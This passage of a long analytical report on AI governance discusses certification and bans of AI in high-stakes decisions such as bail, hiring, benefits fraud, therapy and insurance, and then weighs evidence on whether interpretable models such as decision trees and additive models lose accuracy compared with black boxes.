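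These results show that a label can make people trust AI more, but not that labelled AI is more trustworthy. The six uses were imaginary, so there was no real system to check the extra trust against. Of the label's 35 criteria, 20 concern security and data protection. Nine concern reliability, but the example Scharowski and colleagues give is keeping the service running, not giving correct answers. The label made people more willing to accept an AI's medical diagnosis, though it may have little to do with whether the diagnosis is right. The interviewees who still worried about performance seem to have judged the label more accurately than those it reassured.

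### Marks on software that keeps changing

The Digital Trust Label lasts three years, with two audits in that time. Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for a biometric system and up to five for AI in a regulated product. Software changes faster than that, as the mammography software did during the Swedish trial.

The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The rule resembles Ferrario's test for whether his retrained triage system was still the same system. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, its provider can avoid a new assessment by describing the expected changes in the technical file beforehand.

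Small changes can add up to a large one. A company that updates its hiring tool every week will release 208 versions in four years. If each version recognises 0.05 percentage points fewer of the suitable older applicants, the total loss is more than 10 points, though no single update looks substantial. The company also decides whether an update requires a new assessment, and it has a financial reason to decide against one, especially if the tool is old enough to be exempt from the Act until its design changes significantly.

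An employer that substantially modifies a hiring tool, perhaps by retraining it on its own personnel records, takes over the provider's legal duties. The same can happen to an employer that sets a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants. Many of these employers will probably not realise that they now need a technical file and a conformity assessment.

Forster and colleagues try to make certification continuous. They use the project-management program Jira to link each objective to the evidence for it, and an automated process tests the model. They have identified 95 technical methods for such assessments. If a company ran the tests on every update, it could find a fault within days instead of at the next audit. But developers built many of the available testing tools without regulation in mind, and Forster and colleagues say it is not entirely clear how well these tools suit certification.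 Some checks, such as whether an explanation makes sense, also need human judgement. The 208th version of the hiring tool might pass every automated test even if recruiters had stopped reading the applications it ranks lowest.

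## Prohibiting AI in some decisions

A certificate for a hiring tool is useful only if some version of the tool would be good enough to rely on. People who want to prohibit AI in certain decisions doubt that such a version exists, or that companies would sell it. They also don't think the public should have to prove that each new product isn't good enough.

### Three things a law can ban

Some bans target a practice that would be wrong whoever carried it out. In social scoring, for example, a government or company rates people on their general behaviour and then treats them worse in some unrelated part of life. If a city refused housing to people who quarrelled with their neighbours, recording the quarrels more accurately would only make the scheme more oppressive, so no test result could answer the objection to it. The AI Act bans social scoring only when an AI system is involved, so another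 law would be needed to stop officials from doing it by hand.

Other bans keep AI out of a whole field, such as psychotherapy, and leave the work to people. The argument for them is partly that the people being judged have little power. A defendant cannot choose a court with better software, and Glenn Rodríguez had to work out the faults in his COMPAS score from inside a prison. The argument is also practical. If regulators wait for evidence of harm, each new product can spread before outsiders have tested it, as the first Epic sepsis model did. A flat ban is also fairly easy to check, because inspectors only have to find out whether the police use face recognition, not whether it works equally well on everyone.

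The mildest bans let AI advise but not decide. Because a person makes the decision, an applicant can explain circumstances that the form didn't cover, and the person can make an exception. That person is also answerable for the result. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that people should control morally significant decisions because only people can be morally accountable for them. Staff still get the software's advice, so this kind of ban should reduce accuracy less than stricter bans would. But it protects nobody if staff approve whatever the software recommends.

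### Predicting what people will do

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest argument against using AI in a broad class of decisions. It defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. For example, a college does this if it predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions. Admitting everyone above a certain test score doesn't count, and neither does using software that imitates past admissions officers.

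Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They then studied eight that were widespread, well documented and important in people's lives:

| System | What its users want to know | What it predicts instead | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or missing a court date | Release or bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care or repeated referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
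| HireVue | Job performance | A measure of success after hiring, such as sales | Whom to interview or hire |
| EAB Navigate | Dropping out | Varies, for example enrolment the next autumn | Which students to help |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone assessed the person as high-risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
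| Optum ImpactPro | Medical need | Cost of care | Who gets extra care |
| Velogica | Life-insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to offer insurance |

Wang and colleagues think such systems share seven flaws, including the gap between the second and third columns. ImpactPro is the cost-predicting algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited.

Another flaw is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. If a student is likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, extra tutoring will not keep her. The decision can also change the outcome. For example, setting a higher bail may make a defendant more likely to reoffend.

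Data from one place can mislead people in another. The Public Safety Assessment, a score used before trial, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so courts there detain too many people. Even with perfect local data, some crimes are hard to predict because people commit them on impulse.

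Another flaw is that error rates differ between groups. Developers can adjust the statistics, but this leaves the causes of the inequality in place. Proper appeals are expensive because someone has to explain the model, show people their data and review each complaint, which uses up the savings that developers advertise.

The last flaw is that people change their behaviour to suit the score. US transplant officials once considered allocating kidneys partly by how many years of life each patient would gain. The proposal failed partly because patients would have had a better chance of a transplant if their kidneys failed young, and so less reason to look after their kidneys.

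Wang and colleagues combine these flaws in an invented example. The state of West Dakota drops its minimum driving age and licenses anyone who passes a driving test and has a low predicted risk of an accident. Accidents fall at first. But wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so the system turns away more poor teenagers, and some families move house to improve a child's score. The developers used speeding violations in place of accidents, which are rare, and had no data on drivers under 16, so the model performs worse than they expected. Teenagers who are refused a licence cannot find out why, and those who get one begin to think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks.

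Most readers would reject the West Dakota scheme, and Wang and colleagues think that people accept similar systems in courts and hiring only because they are used to them. Wang and colleagues propose a presumption that any such system is illegitimate, rather than an absolute ban. To overcome it, a developer would have to answer 27 questions about the seven flaws, and could not go ahead without satisfactory answers. At present, critics have to prove harm after a system is in use.

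Wang and colleagues found concrete evidence of six of the seven flaws in COMPAS, but only partial or circumstantial evidence of any in Velogica. Such evidence could be their own analysis or research on a similar product. They also chose prominent systems, and a system that has already caused a scandal is easier to document. The eight cases therefore show that the flaws are common among well-known systems, but not that every system has them. The better argument for generalizing is that the flaws come from steps every developer has to take: choosing a target, finding past data and turning a prediction into a decision.

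The economist Jens Ludwig, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others have defended prediction by arguing that many policy decisions are like deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one does not change the weather, so the decision requires only a good forecast. Wang and colleagues reply that they have not found any real policy decision like this.

A harder objection is that judges also predict. A judge setting bail guesses whether the defendant will come back, based on experience with other people, and usually learns who was arrested, not who committed a crime. Most of the seven flaws affect that guess too, so banning the software would not remove them. Wang and colleagues suggest ways to avoid predicting, such as choosing among qualified applicants by lottery or helping defendants get to court. They admit that a lottery would not suit bail, and that a flawed system may be legitimate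 if every alternative is worse.

Their case is strongest where a government imposes a severe burden on someone who has no choice, as in detention before trial. It is weaker for a lender with many competitors, and weaker still for a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday.

### Decisions that need reasons

Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not the technology used to make it. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but accepts "I don't know" if she suddenly starts dancing. Similarly, refusing a loan requires a reason, while choosing a chess move does not. He concludes that nobody should use opaque machine learning for decisions that require reasons, although organisations may still automate them with rules written by people.

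Robbins thinks that requiring explanations for machine learning decisions, which many people would prefer to prohibition, leads to a catch-22. Suppose software refuses a loan and lists the applicant's height and neighbourhood as the reasons. A bank employee can reject that explanation only if they know which considerations are acceptable, such as debts and savings. But if the bank knows the acceptable considerations, it can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning.

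This doesn't follow, because we can know which facts should count without knowing how much each should count. A bank may be sure that missed payments matter but not know whether one missed payment should lower a score by two points or five. Rudin's points-based scores use numbers learned from past cases and still give Ana a reason she can check. Robbins notes that he is writing about deep learning, and his argument is much stronger there. It supports keeping black boxes out of decisions that require reasons, but not keeping out every system that learns from data.

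Robbins would allow opaque systems where a decision needs no reason. He mentions software that flags suspicious card payments, which the customer can simply confirm, and software that recognises cancerous moles. Doctors can't easily say what a malignant mole looks like either, and Robbins thinks the only consequence of a positive result is a biopsy. But a patient whose cancer the software misses may go untreated, and Robbins points out that such software did worse on dark skin. The line between decisions that do and don't need reasons is therefore harder to draw than his examples suggest, and some philosophers would deny that anyone is owed reasons for an accurate system's decisions.

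### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

People who want to ban automated systems that flag welfare applicants as suspicious most often cite the Netherlands. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a model that learned from past cases to score applications for childcare benefit. Civil servants checked the applications that scored high, but were not shown why the model had flagged them. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score.

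If a check turned up a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, officials could demand a whole year's benefit back, and some families ended up owing more than they earned in a year. Wang and colleagues put the number of parents wrongly accused of fraud at 30,000. Many of the decisions rested on incorrect data that the parents could not correct. The prime minister and his cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

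The model made no decisions itself, but it led officials to suspect families with foreign nationality, and neither the parents nor the officials could examine the grounds for that suspicion.

But Wang and colleagues go too far when they write that the algorithm accused the parents. Officials accused them, and until 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the officials' view that the law required full repayment even for small mistakes. Investigators also pursued hundreds of families because they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, and they didn't need a model to pick out each family. A ban on AI deciding alone would have changed little, since a civil servant handled every flagged application. Banning the model altogether would have removed one source of discrimination but left the repayment rule in place. The AI Act does not ban software for flagging benefit fraud.

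### Europe's list of banned practices

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the practices that the EU prohibits. Most of the bans have applied since February 2025. They also cover AI that manipulates people in seriously harmful ways or exploits their age, disability or poverty, and databases built by collecting face pictures indiscriminately from the internet. The bans closest to high-stakes decisions all have limits:

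| Banned practice | What stays legal |
|---|---|
| Social scoring | Treatment that is justified, in proportion and related to the original behaviour |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality | Supporting a human assessment based on facts directly linked to a crime |
| Recognising emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses, such as checking whether a pilot is tired |
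| Using biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexual orientation | Labelling and filtering sets of data |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Three kinds of search, and the sale of the software |

WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) explains the limits on crime prediction and the distinction between using and selling police software. The examples for emotion recognition and data labelling come from the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*.

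Police may use live face recognition to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes such as trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must allow this, and a court or an independent authority must approve it, though in an emergency police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage.

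In 2026 the EU added bans on AI that generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that earlier in the year, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors.

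The wording of this ban is useful to anyone drafting another, although generating these images is not a high-stakes decision. A provider could easily describe a product that undresses people as a general photo editor. The European Parliament and Council therefore banned the sale of systems designed to produce such images, and of systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce them and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A user breaks the law only by using a system for that purpose. The amended law does not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images.

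The Act does not apply to military AI. More than a decade of UN talks on autonomous weapons has produced no binding treaty, although the UN Secretary-General called for one by 2026.

### Therapy and medical insurance in US states

In August 2025 Illinois prohibited AI therapy. Licensed therapists there may use AI for notes and scheduling, but may not let it talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions on its own. Companies cannot offer AI therapy directly, and fines can reach $10,000 per violation. Nevada had passed a similar law two months earlier that also prohibits companies from claiming their AI can provide mental health care.

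The case for these laws is that a client in crisis may not recognise bad advice, and a chatbot can't lose its licence for giving it. But the laws also take an option away from people who can't find or afford a therapist. In a 2025 Dartmouth College trial with 210 adults, a chatbot called Therabot reduced symptoms of depression more than a waiting list did. The researchers monitored the conversations and did not compare the chatbot with human therapists. Still, a ban on all AI therapy would cover Therabot even if later trials found it as good as a therapist.

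California's narrower ban, which covers medical insurance, took effect in January 2025. An insurer's software may not deny, delay or change care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own history. Insurers may still approve care automatically, so patients can get quick approval and insurers pay for a professional's time only when they want to deny care. Arizona, Maryland and Texas passed related laws in 2025.

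The requirement to consider the patient's history matters. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer program to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. A doctor had signed off on every rejection, so a law that required only a signature would have made no difference.

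### What a ban costs

Suppose people make the wrong decision in 8% of 100,000 cases a year, and an AI system would do so in 6%. Banning the system would result in 8,000 errors a year instead of 6,000. If nothing else differs, the ban is justified only if the average AI error does at least a third more harm than the average human one, which it might for several reasons.

When lenders use the same AI system, they repeat its errors. Suppose 100,000 reliable borrowers each apply to three lenders. If loan officers wrongly refuse 8% of them and make their mistakes independently, all three lenders will refuse only about 51 people. If the lenders use the same system and it wrongly refuses 6%, all three will refuse the same 6,000 people. Loan officers share prejudices, so the true human figure would be well above 51, but the gap could still be very large.

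If nobody can successfully challenge an AI error, all 6,000 of the AI's errors stand. A ban would then leave fewer errors uncorrected, as long as appeals corrected more than a quarter of the 8,000 human errors.

**Errors concentrated on one group.** Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 people belong to a minority. The system misjudges 24% of them and 4% of everyone else, which is still 6,000 errors in total. Human decision-makers misjudge 8% of each group. A ban would spare the minority 1,600 errors and cause 3,600 more among the majority. Anyone who supports the ban for this reason must think an error against a member of the minority is at least 2.25 times as bad as one against a member of the majority, perhaps because it adds to other disadvantages.

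**Harm to rights.** Live face recognition intrudes on everyone who walks past the camera, including people it identifies correctly. Among 100,000 people, 2,000 extra errors is one for every 50 people, so a small intrusion on everyone could outweigh them. Many supporters of bans would reject this arithmetic because they think a right should not give way just because the total benefit is large.

The figures for a real ban are rarely this clear. Robbins describes software that listens to emergency calls and recognises cardiac arrests with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and does so 30 seconds sooner on average. But in a Danish randomised trial of such alerts, operators who received them did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than operators without them. The harm from a ban depends on how staff would have used the software, and may be much less than the software's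 accuracy suggests.

The harm from a ban can also grow without anybody noticing. If the system in the example improved until it was wrong in only 4% of cases, the ban would lead to 4,000 extra errors a year, and it might prevent the trials that would reveal this. Setting a review date partly solves this problem. The AI Act requires the EU to keep the list in Article 5 under review, although the 2026 review made it longer.

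### How bans fail

Companies can sometimes avoid a ban by changing how they describe a product. An app that offers "wellness support" may fall outside a law on therapy, and Illinois exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. The AI Act bans crime prediction based "solely" on profiling or personality, so a developer who adds a few facts about past offences can argue that the ban does not apply. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their category also has unclear boundaries, because a judge may treat a score as one factor among several.

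Bans on AI deciding alone are especially easy to avoid, since a company can pay someone to click "approve". EU data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions with serious effects since 2018, but lenders could say their clerks made the final decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of this loophole by ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

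Enforcement has been slow. Breaking Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to Euronews (2026), and authorities can take the product off the market. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that a year after the first bans began to apply, no authority had announced any action under them. This may be partly because companies dropped the banned practices, or because fines became possible only in August 2025. Responsibility is also scattered, and several authorities in the same country sometimes enforce different bans.

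The newest bans have similar problems. The Brussels Times reported that 81 members of the European Parliament warned in November 2026 that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban on AI apps that create sexual images without consent. The Commission's guidelines on that ban were only a draft when it took effect. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) gives 8 January 2027 as the end of the consultation. Until the Commission finishes the guidelines, providers have to judge for themselves which safeguards are adequate.

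Politicians can also weaken or remove a ban. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Loosening a ban is sensible if the technology has improved enough, but politicians may act for other reasons.

New Orleans banned its police from using face recognition in December 2020. Violent crime then rose, and in July 2022 the city council let the police use it again to identify suspects in violent crimes. Officers were supposed to send a picture of a particular suspect to a state centre, where trained examiners would run the search, and the department had to report its searches to the council. In May 2025 The Washington Post revealed that a private network of cameras had been scanning the faces of passers-by since 2023 and sending alerts straight to officers' phones. The alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests,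 none of which appeared in the reports to the council. The police chief had paused the alerts a month earlier, but the cameras belonged to a non-profit, which could keep scanning.

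## Whether models people can follow are less accurate

Robbins would keep black boxes out of decisions that need reasons, and Rudin would keep them out wherever an interpretable model performs just as well. Neither rule has much of a downside if interpretable models are about as accurate as black boxes. In recent tests on tables of facts about people, the best interpretable models either matched the best black boxes or trailed them by up to about five percentage points. For images and ordinary language, no interpretable model matches the strongest black boxes.

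The dispute is easy to muddle, because a carelessly built points score will lose to a well-tuned black box and that proves very little. The useful comparison is between the best models of each kind:

accuracy gap = accuracy of the best model of any kind − accuracy of the best interpretable model.

The best model of any kind must be at least as accurate as the best interpretable model, because "any kind" includes interpretable models. Rudin claims that the gap in accuracy is close to zero for one sort of data. Nobody can measure the gap directly, because researchers can only compare the best models they have found so far. A decision tree may be less accurate because they used a poor method for growing it. The size of the gap matters more than whether there is one. For a lender with 100,000 applicants a year, a gap of one percentage point means 1,000 more wrong decisions a year.

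### Why many models can be equally good

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Breiman still thought that accurate models generally had to be complex. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the Rashomon effect undermines this view, because if there are many good models, some are likely to be simple.

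Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this precise. The Rashomon set contains every model *f* in some family for which

error(*f*) ≤ error(best model) + θ.

If θ is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. Concluding that a large set includes a simple model also requires assuming that simple models can closely imitate complex ones. For example, a wavy curve might show how the risk of default changes with age. If many slightly different curves fit the records almost as well, a smoother one is probably among them.

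*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why data about people tend to produce large Rashomon sets. Whether someone is arrested in the next two years depends partly on things that no record contains, such as whether they will find a job. Statisticians call this noise. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases, and noise then reverses a fifth of the outcomes at random. The model's error rate rises to 23% (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2), and the variance of its errors, *e*(1 − *e*) for an error rate of *e*, rises from 0.048 to 0.177.

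Higher variance makes a model more likely to fit accidents in the training cases and do worse on new ones. Careful analysts notice this when they test on held-out cases, and they switch to a simpler family of models, such as trees with fewer levels. In a simpler family, a larger share of the models performs nearly as well as the best one. Semenova, Chen and colleagues observed this on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. So noise tends to lead analysts to simpler models and also makes good ones easier to find.

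The argument is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. The argument also depends on θ. Setting θ at 0.01 treats 100 extra errors in 10,000 cases as no difference, so whoever chooses θ decides how many extra errors to accept in exchange for a readable model.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats an easy test from the work of Semenova, Rudin and Parr for guessing whether it is worthwhile to search for an accurate model that people can follow. The test is to train several very different kinds of model on the same data. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large. Different kinds of model did perform about equally well in Rudin's work on New York's electricity grid.

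Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because he considered only straight-line models and trees built with CART, a method he had published with others in 1984. CART grows a tree by rules of thumb instead of searching for the best tree overall. Computers can now find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. This matters for the evidence below, because researchers still often use CART to represent readable models.

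### When a simple rule is unfair

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) raise a more fundamental objection to simple models in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*. They define a simple rule as one that groups people by some of the facts about them, ignores the rest, and gives everyone in a group the group's average score. Short rule lists and shallow trees work this way. Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that fewer people in a disadvantaged group have the qualities that predict success, but that membership itself makes no difference. They prove that if a simple rule lumps together people with different prospects, some more complex rule would select better candidates and also more people from the disadvantaged group.

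They give the example of a college that stops reading application essays. Suppose that 200 applicants with the same grades want 100 places, 100 of them from well-funded schools and 100 from poorly funded ones. In the first group, 60 applicants write strong essays, and in the second, 30 do. If admitted, 90% of the strong writers will graduate, as will 50% of the others.

| How the college chooses | Places for poor-school applicants | Expected graduates |
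|---|---|---|
| Ignores essays and draws lots | 50 | 68 |
| Admits poor-school applicants with strong essays, then draws lots | 59 | 72 |
| Admits everyone with a strong essay, then draws lots | 36 | 86 |
| Ignores essays and admits only well-funded schools' applicants | 0 | 74 |

The second method beats the first on both counts, as the theorem guarantees some method will. The last row illustrates Kleinberg and Mullainathan's other main result. A college that ignores essays can gain six graduates by rejecting everyone from poor schools, because an applicant's school is a clue to the unread essay. If the college read every essay, knowing the school would add nothing. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to US rules that stop employers from asking about criminal records. A field experiment found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after such rules took effect, perhaps because employers used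 race to guess who had a record.

The theorem is less damaging to readable models than it sounds. The most accurate method in the table gives applicants from poor schools only 36 places, so a black box trained only for accuracy could easily be less fair than a simple rule. The fairer method is more complex than drawing lots, but anyone can follow it. It does treat equally good essays differently depending on the writer's group, which discrimination law might forbid if the groups were races or sexes.

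Kleinberg and Mullainathan also assume that the decision-maker could know each applicant's true prospects, whereas the argument from noise is about what anyone can learn from limited records. An additive model that uses every available fact does not seem simple by their definition. Their result is still a good reason not to drop a relevant fact just to shorten a form.

### Which kidneys to offer out of turn

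A study of transplants from October 2026 shows what can be lost by using a readable model. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from dead donors in the US in 2023 were never transplanted. Coordinators offer each kidney to compatible patients in order of priority, and it deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept. If a kidney seems hard to place, they can skip the patients at the front of the queue, but that is unfair to those patients if one of them would soon have taken it.

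In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), Pollack, Daillak and colleagues trained models to predict whether a patient would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They treated keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the queue as twice as bad as skipping the queue needlessly. If *p* is the chance of early acceptance, keeping to the queue has an expected loss of 1 − *p* and skipping it has an expected loss of 0.5*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 2/3, so the models recommend skipping the queue when *p* is lower.

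The black box, built with a method called XGBoost, combines many small trees that correct one another's errors. The clinical score is a standard index of kidney quality. Pollack and colleagues tested every model on the same 21,574 kidneys, none of which they had used for training:

| Model | Accuracy | Extra errors compared with the black box | Average cost per kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 81.5% | none | 0.131 |
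| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 80.1% | about 300 | 0.140 |
| Single decision tree | 78.8% | about 580 | 0.151 |
| Logistic regression on five facts | 75.8% | about 1,230 | 0.165 |
| Clinical score, adjusted to past results | 73.9% | about 1,640 | 0.180 |
| Clinical score, plain cut-off | 74.4% | about 1,530 | 0.245 |

The more complex models did better, as people who believe in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability would expect. But the single tree achieved nearly two-thirds of the black box's improvement over the adjusted clinical score. The last two rows show that accuracy can mislead, since the plain cut-off is slightly more accurate than the adjusted score but makes more serious mistakes.

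Pollack and colleagues then built a rule-based system from the single tree and 80 rules taken from the random forest. Each rule has a range for the chance of early acceptance, and the system acts on a rule only if the whole range lies on one side of 2/3. For example, one rule is to recommend skipping the queue if the clinical score is very poor, more than 20% of the kidney's filters are scarred and its blood vessels are damaged. If no rule meets the 2/3 test, or if the tree and the other rules contradict each other, the system refers the kidney for review.

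In the test, the rules decided 93.5% of the kidneys and the black box decided the rest. Overall accuracy was 80.2%. Pollack and colleagues report a gap of 1.4 points before rounding, or about 300 kidneys, between this combination and the black box alone. The comparison favors the rules because the black box decided the remaining 6.5% in both cases. In a hospital, a person might review those kidneys instead, and nobody has measured how well people would do.

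Most of the extra errors came from a small group of difficult kidneys. When the tree and the forest's rules were both certain and agreed, the system made about 70 more errors than the black box on 17,121 kidneys. When only one of them was certain, it made about 220 more errors than the black box on 3,060 kidneys. A hospital could also send those 3,060 for review, but staff would then have to review 21% of all kidneys.

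This is real evidence against Rudin's view, because she expects readable models to do as well as any other on noisy, tabular data like these. But Pollack and colleagues grew their tree with CART and did not report results for an additive model or a fully optimised tree, so a readable model that closes the gap may exist. The conclusion also depends heavily on the choice of θ. If θ were 0.02, the rule-based system would count as equal to the black box, despite the difference of 300 kidneys.

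The models learned to predict which kidneys patients and doctors had accepted, and those decisions may have been wrong. Doctors have often refused kidneys with acute injury, but recent studies suggest that many of these work well after transplant. When Pollack and colleagues used a language model to compare the 113 rules with medical research, it suggested reversing eight of them, six because of acute injury. The black box was trained on the same refusals and presumably learned the same pattern, but it has no written rule for a doctor to question. Some of its extra accuracy may come from predicting mistaken decisions better.

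However, the black box also flagged more of the kidneys that hospitals had thrown away despite acceptable quality scores. It flagged 2,079 of these 2,738 kidneys, and the rule-based system flagged 1,920. If skipping the queue would have saved even half of the 159 extra kidneys, about 80 more people would have received one.

### Smaller gaps in other tables

In Denmark, replacing a grade average with any statistical model mattered far more than which model replaced it. Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025), in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, used school grades to predict which students would complete their degrees. They compared several models with a ranking by grade average and study programme. Given 1,000 pairs of one graduate and one dropout, the models would put the graduate higher this often:

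| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) | 696 |
| Logistic regression | 685 |
| Boosted trees | 685 |
| LSTM (an older type of neural network) | 674 |
| Grade average and study programme | up to 646 |

Logistic regression gains 39 pairs over the grade average, and the transformer gains only 11 more. The different kinds of model also get similar scores, which by the rule of thumb suggests a large Rashomon set.

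Nielsen and colleagues then simulated a 10% cut in student numbers. The students rejected using the models had a graduation rate at least 9.8 percentage points lower than those rejected using grade averages. Everyone in the simulation had actually enrolled, so no outcomes were missing, whereas lenders can't observe whether the applicants they reject would have repaid. Both neural networks did better than logistic regression in this test, so the ranking of models depends partly on the measure.

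Additive models sometimes match black boxes. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) reproduces a comparison of one additive model, the explainable boosting machine, with XGBoost. The AUCs were, respectively, 0.928 and 0.927 for predicting income, 0.981 for both in detecting card fraud, and 0.898 and 0.851 for diagnosing heart disease. But these figures come from the documentation for the additive model's own software, and Liyanage and Thayasivam got only 0.887 when they ran the heart disease test themselves. In the documentation, even logistic regression beat XGBoost on heart disease, with an AUC of 0.895, possibly because complex models often do badly on small datasets.

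Kruschel and colleagues have compared additive models more systematically. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, describe that work as strong evidence against a trade-off, though it left out other kinds of readable model. Their own study is much broader, with 16 interpretable methods and 216 datasets, but it compares these methods only with one another, so it cannot show whether any of them matches a black box in accuracy.

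It is more useful to someone who has already decided on a readable model. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, usually did best at predicting amounts, such as prices. No method was consistently best at yes-or-no predictions, which include most of the high-stakes decisions discussed so far. Billa and colleagues could not reliably tell from a dataset's characteristics which method would do best, so a hospital that tries one readable model and finds it inadequate should try several others before giving up on readable models.

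They also found that methods designed to produce very short models took significantly longer to train. This is a drawback, but it arises when developers build or update a model, and it is usually small compared with the harm from wrong decisions about people.

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understood models for public policy. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also that interpretable models were no easier to explain than black boxes, possibly because extra information about a model can confuse people. If this is true more widely, an organisation could give up some accuracy for a readable model that its staff understand little better. An expert, or a prisoner disputing his score, could still check exactly how a readable model worked.

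### New black boxes for tables

In her 2025 paper, Rudin argued that complex neural networks had not made, and could not make, real headway on many noisy problems. Tabular foundation models are a serious challenge to that view. These are neural networks that developers train in advance, often on millions of artificial tables. A user supplies past cases with known outcomes along with a new case, and the network predicts the new case's outcome without further training.

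Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, tested one of the strongest, TabICLv2, on four public collections of datasets. They also tested their own partly readable method, called TICL³. The table gives average accuracy:

| Collection | TabICLv2 | TICL³ | Explainable boosting machine | Best tree-based black box | Logistic regression |
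|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69 datasets) | 87.2% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 88.0% | 87.7% | 86.5% | 86.7% | 80.6% |
| TALENT (181) | 83.0% | 81.7% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 83.9% | 83.3% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 78.0% |

The additive model comes within a point of the older, tree-based black boxes on three of the four collections, and is slightly ahead on one. It trails TabICLv2, a newer black box, by 1.4 to 5.1 points, so the readable models, which had nearly caught up, are behind again.

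These results don't settle whether models people can follow are less accurate for high-stakes decisions. The collections mix many subjects, and the averages don't separate noisy problems from predictable ones, so most of TabICLv2's lead could come from problems where Rudin would expect complex models to win. Eisenberg and colleagues used no more than 1,600 training cases per dataset, whereas a hospital or lender may have far more. Billa and colleagues warn that researchers who introduce a new method can unintentionally favour it in comparisons, though here TabICLv2 beat the researchers' own method.

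TICL³ tries to keep most of a foundation model's accuracy while giving each person a set of weights they can read. It starts with one weighted sum for everybody. For each new person, it uses the foundation model to find similar past cases and adjusts the weights to fit them. It trails TabICLv2 by only 0.3 to 1.6 points.

However, people cannot follow how the foundation model chooses the similar cases, and much of the system's accuracy depends on that choice. On ten datasets, the weighted sum for everybody was right 76% of the time, and the adjustment raised this to 90%. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a fact with a weight of zero can still affect the result. For example, a loan applicant might see that her age had a weight of zero, although the system had used it to choose which past borrowers to compare her with.

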